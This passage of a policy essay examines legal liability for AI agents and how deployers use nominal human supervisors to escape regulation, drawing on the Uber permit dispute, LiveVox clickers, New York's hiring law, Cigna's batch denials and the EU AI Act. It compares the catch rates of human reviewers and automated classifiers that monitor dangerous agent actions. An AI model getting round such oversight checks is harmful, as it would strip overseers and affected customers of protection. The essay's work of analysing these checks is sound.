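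Some cases against vendors and developers are already in court. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim against Workday, which sells software that screens applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employer's agent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

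### Autonomy as an excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The rule covers the refund shop, the company that built its agent and any consultant who adapted it.

The bill removes one defense but creates no new liability. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person was at fault. That last argument still allows a moral crumple zone, because a shop that can't blame its agent may blame the employee who clicked yes (though it will usually have to pay for her negligence), and a developer may blame both her and the shop.

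British regulators have reached a similar position under existing law. Four of them, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, the forum said in March 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not change an organisation's responsibility for legal compliance. The regulators' joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November, they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF letter to ministers, 2026).

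British guidance for businesses goes further. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what its agent does "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. For consumer law, at least, the guidance addresses the gap in the ordinary rule about employees, which doesn't cover software. If a shop's agent wrongly tells customers that cracked goods are not refundable, the shop can't avoid liability by blaming the vendor or saying that no human adviser was involved.

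The UK data protection regulator took the same view in October, when an official said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the regulator also acknowledged that existing law is difficult to apply to how developers train models, and asked for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code. These documents show how regulators intend to enforce the law, but courts will ultimately decide how it applies. They also do little to settle the employee's position, since a company can publicly accept full responsibility and then discipline her.

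### Product liability in the European Union

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm that a defect causes, even if nobody was negligent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes the directive among the laws that bind companies offering AI agents in the EU.

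When a court decides whether an agent is defective, it must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after release. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer should have expected busy supervisors to approve prompts without reading them, and that an agent that is safe only with a tireless supervisor is defective. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

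The directive also helps claimants who can't see inside the software. Htin explains that the court must presume a defect, or its connection to the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can then rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs. The claimant must still show that the defect or the connection is likely, so an accident alone is not enough.

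A nominal supervisor gives the manufacturer little protection under these rules. If a defective product and a third party's mistake together injure someone, the manufacturer is still liable to the victim for the whole loss, though it may be able to recover part of it from the third party. A bystander in Benavides's position would not lose two-thirds of her claim against the manufacturer because the driver was looking for his phone. She would still have to prove a defect, and the driver's inattention does not prove one. If the careless supervisor is the one hurt, a court may reduce the supervisor's compensation.

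The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim. It does not compensate a customer for a refund that an agent wrongly refused or an applicant for a job she didn't get. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers. A shop that only uses an agent usually falls outside it, but one that substantially modifies the agent may become a manufacturer.

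### What does reasonable care cost?

Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, which raises the question of whether a deployer has to pay for a human reviewer. American lawyers often approach such questions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case that happened to concern a missing supervisor. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Hand held that its owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours. His reasoning was that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

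B < P × L

A precaution rarely prevents every accident, so the right side should include only the loss it would prevent. If a reviewer or check stops a share r of harmful actions, the deployer owes the precaution when:

B < r × P × L

Suppose a shop's agent has access to customers' accounts and would cost those customers an expected $100,000 a year if nobody checked it. The shop can hire a reviewer for $60,000 or buy an automated check for $5,000. Suppose also that the reviewer would catch 13.6% of the harm and the automated check 89%, the shares of dangerous commands that people and the classifier stopped in Anthropic's experiment.

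| Precaution | Annual cost | Loss prevented | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | $60,000 | $13,600 | No |
| Automated check alone | $5,000 | $89,000 | Yes |
| Reviewer added to the check | $60,000 | About $570 | No |
| Perfect reviewer added to the check | $60,000 | $11,000 | No |

The third row uses the six commands out of 1,053 that the classifier had allowed but people refused. The fourth row shows the most anyone could add, because the check leaves only $11,000 of expected loss.

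On these figures, a shop that hires the reviewer but leaves out the check is negligent, even though it spends twelve times what the check costs. It has omitted a $5,000 precaution worth $89,000, and the reviewer does not make up for that, even if the shop's lawyers can truthfully say that a person approved every action. A shop that buys the check and employs no reviewer has taken reasonable care as far as these two precautions go.

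Whether a reviewer is worth paying for depends on the expected loss and on how much she catches. If the expected loss is above about $441,000 and no automated check is available, a reviewer who catches 13.6% is worth $60,000. At the original expected loss of $100,000, she would need to catch at least 60%, which is about what Yan's participants managed with clearly described actions. A part-time reviewer may also be worth paying for in addition to the check. If $4,000 of an expert's time, spent on the few riskiest actions, stopped half of the remaining loss, it would prevent $5,500. The formula can therefore require a person in some places and not in others, a distinction that a rule simply requiring "human oversight" does not make.

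The example also treats all errors as equally costly, when a reviewer may catch fewer errors but more of the expensive ones. A check that stops dangerous commands may miss an agent that politely misleads customers. The example leaves out precautions cheaper than either the reviewer or the check, such as denying the agent access to payment details. And if a statute requires a qualified person to make the decision, a shop can't excuse itself by showing that her salary exceeds the losses she prevents.

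Htin raises a different objection, about tasks that nobody can check. He argues that if a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns doctors cannot see, the burden of verification approaches infinity and the formula breaks down. It seems simpler to say that the doctor's catch rate for the AI's errors on this task is close to zero, however much her review costs. Under the formula, she then doesn't have to verify the pattern, and a court can ask about precautions that might work, such as a confirmatory scan or testing the tool on patients whose diagnosis is known.

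In practice, the harder problem is that nobody knows the numbers. A court sees one accident, and afterward almost any precaution looks cheap. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the remaining loss. Even when the shop buys the check and takes every other reasonable precaution, customers still lose an expected $11,000 a year, and under negligence law they bear that loss themselves. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would move that cost to the company.

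### Would liability make the line unnecessary?

If courts made companies pay for the harm their agents cause, lawmakers might not need to define supervision, and regulators might not need to decide how long a proper review takes. A company would gain little from a nominal supervisor, because she would prevent few accidents and the company would pay for the rest. It would have a reason to measure what share of the agent's mistakes she catches and to replace her with a better safeguard.

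*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) supports relying on existing liability law. Herbosch argues that AI resembles traditional products more closely than many scholars assume, and that courts have dealt with similar difficulties before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, they often have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. He recommends targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument is about how tort law should work, so it doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

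Insurance could strengthen the incentive. As Htin explains, a company will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums, and insurers collect accident data from many clients. An insurer could ask for the results of planted-error tests before setting a price. It would then draw its own line between real and nominal supervision, and could revise it as evidence came in.

The strongest reasons for doubt are practical. Liability works slowly. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla was still appealing a year later. A company might replace an agent's underlying model many times in that period. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts will also struggle to trace responsibility through agents that act quickly and across several organisations. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person and checks the agent's authority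 as it acts. This might help identify a defendant, but someone would still have to decide whether the defendant had been careful.

Many victims will never sue. A customer who loses $40 to a wrong refusal won't hire a lawyer, even if the agent does the same to 50,000 others. Consumer regulators and class actions can deal with some of these cases. An agent could also cause more damage than its deployer can pay for, and a small company with few assets has little to lose from a very large judgment. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability could deter useful deployments if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Htin prefers negligence partly because he fears strict liability would burden innovation and open-source development.

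Legislators can also weaken liability. A Florida bill would have restricted punitive damages against makers of advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026. Regulation is just as open to lobbying, which is a reason not to depend entirely on either.

Liability therefore looks most useful where harm is large, easy to trace and within the company's means, as with a car crash or the deletion of a customer's database. It does less for a job applicant whom an agent screens out. She may have a good discrimination claim, but she can't bring it if she never learns that an agent was involved. Colorado requires employers to tell rejected applicants what role the technology played, but only if the employer's tool falls on the automated side of the state's line.

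## How do deployers stay on the lightly regulated side?

A company can lawfully avoid duties meant for automated systems by giving a person a real part in the process or by building a system the statute doesn't cover. It can also keep its system unchanged and interpret the statute aggressively, though a regulator or court may later disagree. If it claims that people do work that nobody does, it is evading the law. The best-documented examples come from self-driving tests, debt collection, recruitment and health insurance. It is often hard to tell whether a company is avoiding the duties lawfully, reading the statute aggressively or evading the law, because the answer depends largely on what the statute requires the person to do.

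### Uber's permit dispute

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco, each with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. The same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop because it had no testing permit, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*. The permit cost $150, and about twenty other companies, including Google and Tesla, already had one.

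California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, the head of Uber's self-driving group argued that Uber's cars did not meet this definition because they needed someone to watch them at all times. The law excluded driver-assistance systems, and he pointed out that thousands of cars with such systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, were already driving in the Bay Area without permits. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole and said it could not "in good conscience" sign up for rules about something it was not doing.

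His reading fits the words of the definition, but under it the testing permit would have covered very little. Companies test with a driver on board because nearly every prototype needs a person watching it. On Uber's reading, a company would have needed a permit only once its car was good enough to drive without a person watching.

The comparison with Tesla was harder to answer. Both companies' cars steered themselves while a driver supervised, and the main difference was that Uber was trying to remove the driver. California's definition, as Uber quoted it, did not mention that aim, whereas Britain's self-driving test depends partly on what a vehicle's designers intended.

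The permit's reporting requirements were a greater burden than its $150 fee. Permit holders had to report crashes and every time a driver took manual control, and the reports became public, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. The DMV's director offered to help Uber through an expedited review that could take as little as three days.

A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the company suspended the test. It trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. (One of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018.) In March 2017 Uber said it would apply for a California permit after all, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

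Uber was interpreting the rules aggressively rather than evading them, since it described its cars openly and nobody disputed how they worked. No court ruled on its argument. California won because it could take the cars off the road by revoking their registrations, but AI agents have no registration to revoke.

### Clicker agents

American debt collectors won with nearly the same argument about telephone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars companies from calling mobile phones with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, unless the person has consented or there is an emergency. The person called can claim $500 for each unlawful call, and up to $1,500 if the company broke the law wilfully.

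Congress defined an autodialler as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. From 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, extended the definition to newer machines that dialled from stored lists. Many courts came to treat the capacity to dial without human intervention as the defining feature.

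Debt collectors work from lists, so this interpretation threatened them. LiveVox sold them a system called Human Call Initiator. The software shows a mobile number to a "clicker agent", who clicks a box to launch the call. If somebody answers, the clicker transfers the call to a "closer agent", who talks to them.

Maurice Collins received 206 of these calls about a student loan in nine months, and they continued after he told the caller to stop. At $500 per call, he could have recovered $103,000. He argued that the clicker's role was not meaningful because she had no button to decline or skip a number and just worked through the list. In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program*, Judge Bumb (2018) acknowledged that the human role "may seem minimal" but ruled against him. Every other court that had examined the clicker's role had reached the same conclusion. The loan agency called landlines,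 which the autodialler restriction did not cover, with a LiveVox system that needed no clicker.

Michelle Ammons, who received 77 calls in 73 days, made the objection more bluntly in 2019, arguing that LiveVox had designed the system to insert "an unnecessary person into the process" to avoid liability. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California also rejected this argument, in *Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service, Inc.* Its appeals court had recently held that a machine could be an autodialler even if a person had to turn it on or trigger it. But the judge distinguished between triggering a machine that then dials by itself and clicking once for every call.

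These courts tested what the machine could do alone, and LiveVox had built one that could not dial without a person. The test did not require the clicker to exercise judgement. Her one useful task was to check that a closer was free before she launched a call, so that whoever answered would have somebody to talk to, but she did nothing to protect Collins from the other 205 calls.

The collectors' argument succeeded where Uber's failed partly because their system's limitation was permanent. Uber's cars needed watching because the technology was immature, and the company was working to change that. LiveVox had deliberately removed automatic dialling and kept the system on separate servers. In a 2016 case that the law firm Morrison Foerster described, the judge accepted that the collector Stellar could in theory hire programmers to rewrite the software, but called this a "pointless endeavor"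 that did not count as a capacity to autodial. The firm advised other companies to choose calling systems in which human intervention is essential. However, a court held that other LiveVox systems Stellar used were an autodialler and that Stellar's chief executive was personally liable, according to The National Law Review's *Court Holds LiveVox Dialer ATDS and Defendant’s CEO Personally Liable*.

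### How the Supreme Court changed the question

The clicker became much less important in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *Facebook v. Duguid*. According to *“Pleas” Don’t Hang Up* (Cook, 2023), the justices held that a device counts as an autodialler only if it has the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. They also declined to adopt a human-intervention test, because every device needs some human intervention and they did not want courts to have to decide "how much automation is too much".

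The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2021) observed that the ruling seemed to deprive companies of a defence that had often worked. Most companies no longer needed it, because a collector that calls named debtors does not generate their numbers at random and so, under this reading, can let software dial the whole list. In *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit confirmed that a machine must generate telephone numbers to count as an autodialer, and that using a random number only to order calls from an existing list is not enough.

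In August 2026 a federal court in Missouri dismissed an autodialler claim against a basement-repair company for this reason. The customer had described delays before a live agent came on the line, a familiar sign of automatic dialling, but she had given the company her number. According to TCPAWorld's *NOT AN AUTODIALER* (2026), few such suits now get far, and the number filed this year is near an all-time low. The court let the customer proceed with her other claim, that the company kept texting after she asked it to stop. The duty to stop applies whether a person or a machine sends the texts.

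Florida's legislators responded to *Duguid* with a wider definition, which covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Having a person click to dial each number would not have kept a system outside that definition, because the software still selected the numbers. In the 114 days after the change, people filed 78 telemarketing cases in Florida's state courts, up from 20 in the 114 days before, although federal filings in the state fell. In 2023 the legislators changed "or" to "and", so having a person do the dialling may again keep a system outside the definition.

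The latest ruling on a clicking system came in January 2026, in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates*. Gail Wofford had received hundreds of calls from the debt collector, which used a LiveVox product called Manual Click. She produced web pages showing that LiveVox sells platforms that can autodial, and compared its technology to a car that could go 120 miles an hour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said LiveVox had put a governor on the car that limited it to 60. The capabilities that mattered were those of the product the collector used.

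Judge Rita Lin relied on a LiveVox executive's statement that Manual Click could not generate or store numbers and needed a person to launch every call. After *Duguid*, the lack of a number generator would have been enough for the same result, even if no person had launched the calls. TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) cautions that Wofford had no lawyer and that no expert examined the system, so the decision is weak evidence of how a better-prepared case would end.

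Using clickers was a lawful design choice under the standards the courts applied. LiveVox built a system that fell outside the legal test, and nobody lied about what the clickers did. The blame lies mostly with the test, because a person's involvement could affect the legal result even if that person made no decisions.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit the quoted phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than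 any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had supported.

Small adjustments can therefore take a tool outside the law's scope. Suppose an employer gives an automated score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. The law applies, because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, though mostly the same people would probably be hired.

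Percentages like these also hold only if every applicant reaches the interview. If 500 people apply and the tool passes 30 of them to a recruiter, the tool's output alone has eliminated the other 470. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, thought such a cut would arguably bring the employer back within the law, but the rules do not specify how many applicants a tool may reject before that happens.

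Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside once the final rules came out with the narrower wording, saying they had "enough substantial human involvement". Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, thought companies could reasonably say that their tools did not outweigh other factors. He also said that recruiters often would not look at all of the lowest-ranked applications, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ranking is only one factor.

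Companies discussed other ways to avoid the law's requirements. One was to stop using the tools for jobs in New York, which would be lawful and would protect the city's applicants as the law intended. Another was to "publish" the audit only to candidates, an aggressive reading of a law that requires employers to post the results publicly on their websites.

An employer that decides the law does not cover it does not have to tell anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether they are covered. This is slightly too strong, because the city can disagree and fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the city first has to find out that the employer uses a tool and how much weight the employer gives it.

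For a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit means that the employer was breaking the law, had no such tool, or had concluded that its tool was outside the definition.

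A larger search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The percentages are not directly comparable, since some of that software does no scoring and not every large company hires in New York, but those reasons seem unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Lobbying may have contributed. *Auditing the Audits* cites research showing that industry pressure shaped the law's definition, and according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

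In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". As DLA Piper explains, the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' postings and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings.

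The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These should help, because inspectors can watch whether a recruiter opens the lowest-ranked applications. Relying only on published audits would lead inspectors to miss employers that decided they did not need an audit.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

An employer in New York can avoid an audit by saying that a person makes the decision. In health insurance, some rules require a doctor to decide, so insurers are tempted to have a doctor sign off without reviewing the case.

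In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published the investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. They reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PXDX to check claims against a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for a given test or procedure. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described clicking to submit the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

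Doctors would need 100 hours to sign 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and 15,000 hours if they spent three minutes on each. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors who signed the denials supervised the software only nominally.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that it used the software to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and that no one lost care because the checks came after treatment. A mechanical check may well be a sensible way to handle a wrongly coded blood test. That would be a good reason to let software deny such claims openly, with an easy appeal, instead of having a doctor sign the denials.

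Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that they were entitled to have a doctor decide whether their treatment was medically necessary, and that a batch signature was not such a decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge considered only whether the allegations could support a case if they were true, and made no finding on what the doctors did.

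If a trial confirms the allegations, this would be the clearest example of evasion among these cases. LiveVox told courts exactly what its clickers did, whereas a doctor's name on a denial implies that the doctor considered the claim, and the patient cannot tell how long that took. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act would prohibit this, but the state would need records like those the journalists obtained to catch an insurer that ignores the law.

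### Keeping a car at level 2

Carmakers can stay on the lightly regulated side through how they classify a product. SAE's levels depend on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver. If a company makes a feature more capable but still requires the driver to supervise it, the company can keep the feature at level 2, where the driver remains responsible.

Levandowski relied on this comparison in 2016. Tesla later used the classification itself. In correspondence with the DMV that became public in 2021, it described its "Full Self-Driving" feature for city streets as a level 2 system, which put it outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. Its customers could therefore try out unfinished software on public roads without the permits and reports that a company testing with its own trained drivers would need.

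The label is accurate if the car needs watching, and claiming a higher level too early would be far more dangerous. It becomes misleading when the company tells regulators that the driver must watch but tells buyers that the car drives itself. The plaintiffs in the *Benavides* case accused Tesla of overselling Autopilot in this way.

Legislators have mostly regulated level 2 lightly while restricting what companies may say about it. Since 2023 California has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial-automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. A similar restriction takes effect in Britain in January 2027. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration instead ordered companies to report certain crashes involving either level 2 features or more automated cars. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting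 by choosing level 2, although the details it must report differ.

### Recurring moves and the drafting answers

The same few moves appear in most of these disputes, and courts or legislators have tried an answer to each.

| Move | Where it appeared | Drafting answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a token person | Clicker agents | California's privacy rules require the person to understand the output, analyse it and have authority to change the decision | Whether she analysed anything is hard to check |
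| Label the output as advice | New York employers that call a score one factor among several | Colorado covers output that materially influences a decision, and presumes influence when the two match | A reviewer may have reached the same answer independently |
| Keep the person but cut her time | The Cigna allegations | California and Arizona require clinicians to consider the individual case before a denial | Neither law sets a minimum time |
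| Split the decision into parts | Tools that remove most applicants before a recruiter looks | EU trading law counts an automated decision at any stage | It also covers processes with a careful person at other stages |
| Call the product assistance | Uber's test cars, level 2 features | Britain tests what a feature is intended and able to do, and restricts the words that sellers may use | A company can still stay at level 2 if its marketing is careful |
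| Decide privately that the law does not apply | New York employers without audits | The EU's AI Act requires a provider to document why it considers a listed system not to be high-risk | A regulator still has to ask for the document and read it |

The claim that deployers will use these moves with AI agents is a prediction from other industries, since none of these cases involves an agent. No ruling, enforcement action or study discussed here shows a deployer giving an agent a nominal supervisor to avoid a legal duty. Part of the reason may be that there has been little to avoid, since California's and Colorado's duties on automated decisions do not begin until January 2027. The nearest evidence is lawyers' advice to clients and trade groups' requests to regulators, neither of which shows what deployers do.

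The prediction is plausible because the moves cost less with an agent. A debt collector had to pay people to click, while the online shop could add an approval box to its hiring agent and have a recruiter it already employs do the clicking. The box would also record how long she took, as Cigna's system did, but a deployer that kept no such record might lose in court, as Uber did in Amsterdam.

Collins's clicker would clearly have failed California's three-part test, because she had no authority over any number on her screen. The case would have been harder if LiveVox had added a skip button and a day's training, even if the clickers had gone on launching every call. A regulator would then have to show that they were not analysing anything, which is easy after 200,000 clicks without a skip but much harder after a few hundred with an occasional skip.

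Under Colorado's presumption of influence, the shop would gain little by calling the agent's recommendations advice. It could instead have the agent write a neutral summary with no recommendation. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can have the same effect as a low score, and the state could prove that effect only if it noticed the omission.

Splitting a decision is the tactic best suited to agents, because their work already consists of steps. The shop might use one agent to remove incomplete applications, a second to summarise the rest, and a third to draft interview questions. Each agent would look like a clerical aid, and a recruiter would make the final choice among the ten remaining applicants. But for most applicants, the outcome would depend on how the first agent interpreted "incomplete".

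A rule that applies at every stage, like the one for trading firms, would cover that first agent. But if such a rule applied to every business, it could treat a hiring process as automated because software had sorted the applications by date. Businesses made a similar complaint about spreadsheets and calculators in California's early drafts. Colorado avoids some of this problem by excluding incidental and clerical uses, but the shop can then argue that checking for incomplete applications is clerical work.

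## Do duties that depend on monitoring work, and what could replace them?

Some duties depend on what a person does alongside a machine. Debt collectors escaped such duties by hiring people to click, and employers did so by calling an automated score one factor among several. A rule for AI agents has a similar weak point if it uses a monitoring trigger, meaning that its duties apply only when nobody supervises the agent. Lawmakers can instead require supervision, as the EU has done, or tie duties to something else, such as how much harm an agent can do.

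Four tests help to compare these options:

- Does the trigger track risk, so that the heaviest duties fall on the agents likely to do the most harm?
- Can a regulator observe whether it applies?
- Does it resist avoidance, or can a deployer escape the duties without making its agent any safer?
- Does it reward safer design, by lightening the duties of a deployer that reduces harm?

### The case for a monitoring trigger

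A monitoring trigger does not cover simple tools. When the shop's employee uses an agent only to look up orders, she makes the decision herself and will usually notice if it brings up the wrong order. A rule that covered every tool with some influence on a decision could include spreadsheets and calculators, as California's commenters worried.

The trigger also suits cases where a person's job is to decide. A doctor who uses software to help read a scan already owes duties to her patient and can lose her licence for neglecting them. If she really makes up her own mind, there is less reason to regulate the software as though it had decided.

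An exemption for supervised agents can also lead a company to pay for supervision it would otherwise skip. Suppose the duties on unsupervised agents would cost the company $50,000 a year and a careful reviewer would cost $60,000. The exemption cuts the net cost of employing her to $10,000 a year.

Judges are also used to asking whether somebody paid reasonable attention, as they often do in negligence cases. The Amsterdam judges assessed Uber's fraud team without a technical standard for supervision.

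These arguments are strongest when there are few decisions, each one is important, and a person has time to read the file on it. They apply better to a loan officer who weighs a credit score against payslips and an interview than to an employee who gets 600 refund proposals a day.

### The case against it

The harm that gets past a supervisor depends on how often the agent makes errors, how serious they are and how many she catches. Her presence alone doesn't determine any of these. Yan's participants stopped a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did, but under a rule that only requires a person to approve each action, both groups would count as equally good supervisors.

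A regulator can easily check whether a person was present, but not whether she was thinking. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Until someone found out, the records would have shown that a human was doing the work.

Presence is also cheap to supply, as LiveVox's clickers showed.

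The trigger can even penalise a deployer for becoming safer. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year and its supervisor stops 14% of them. The other 860 go ahead, and the deployer owes no duties because a person approved them all. If the deployer replaces her with an automated check that stops 89%, only 110 go ahead, a fall of 87%, but the deployer now owes every duty in the law. If the supervisor costs $60,000 a year and the check costs $5,000, duties that cost more than $55,000 a year would make it cheaper to keep the supervisor.

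A shrewd shop would buy the check and also keep the employee whose job is to click. The check would make its customers safer, so the law would do less damage than the arithmetic suggests, but the shop would still be paying for a job that achieves almost nothing.

A stricter definition of supervision, like California's, does better on risk and avoidance because it excludes reviewers who only click to approve. But it is harder to observe, since a regulator can seldom tell whether a reviewer analysed anything, and it still takes no account of good automated checks.

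### Green's argument about false reassurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and concluded that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that most people lack. This broader objection also applies to laws that require supervision.

Officials already make the final decision in most high-stakes uses of government algorithms, so limiting "solely" automated decisions changes little there. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Other policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the person can override the algorithm,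 understands it and considers other information. Green argues that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

Green then argues that these policies cause harm themselves, because they make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. COMPAS is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court should have asked whether it was accurate enough to do so.

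The policies also shift blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for the department using it at all.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs there, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the split between human and software decisions would depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how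 trustworthy the algorithm is. Refunds under a clear policy need little discretion, so an agent that has passed rigorous tests should make most of those decisions. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Suppose a customer misses the thirty-day limit because she was in hospital. An agent that refuses her has applied the policy correctly, but an employee can see that the policy fits her case badly. Green largely agrees and leaves decisions that need this kind of judgement mainly to people.

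Human reviewers also give customers somebody to argue with. *A Warm Body in the Loop*, an essay by Schwemer and Koivisto on Verfassungsblog (2025), asks whether a right to human intervention has any corrective power or is largely symbolic. Green doubts the value of such a right because many people never learn that they can use it, and those who use it have already been harmed. But a person who hears appeals has an easier job than one who watches a feed. The customer tells her where to look, and errors should be far more common among complaints than among all refunds, which makes her less likely to miss them.

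A third reply is that somebody must be accountable. Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight, because failure is an ordinary part of turning a goal into actions. They would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them, with independent reviews and access to records after an incident. Their proposal is compatible with Green's view, because the people who chose the system would be accountable along with those who operate it.

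Green's evidence fits some agents better than others. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify when they are made. But an employee who opens the order can verify that a $40 kettle does not justify a $180 refund. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could help, such as asking people to decide before they see the recommendation. His evidence therefore does not show that nobody can supervise any agent. His demand for evidence before anybody relies on a supervisor is much harder to dispute. Public approval is the part of his proposal that is hardest to apply to a shop, which has no electorate, though a regulator or an insurer could demand the same evidence.

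### The EU AI Act makes supervision a duty

Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest duties depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component in a regulated product listed in Annex I.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose. The shop's hiring agent is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

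The companies then have a duty to ensure supervision. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply qualified people to oversee it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

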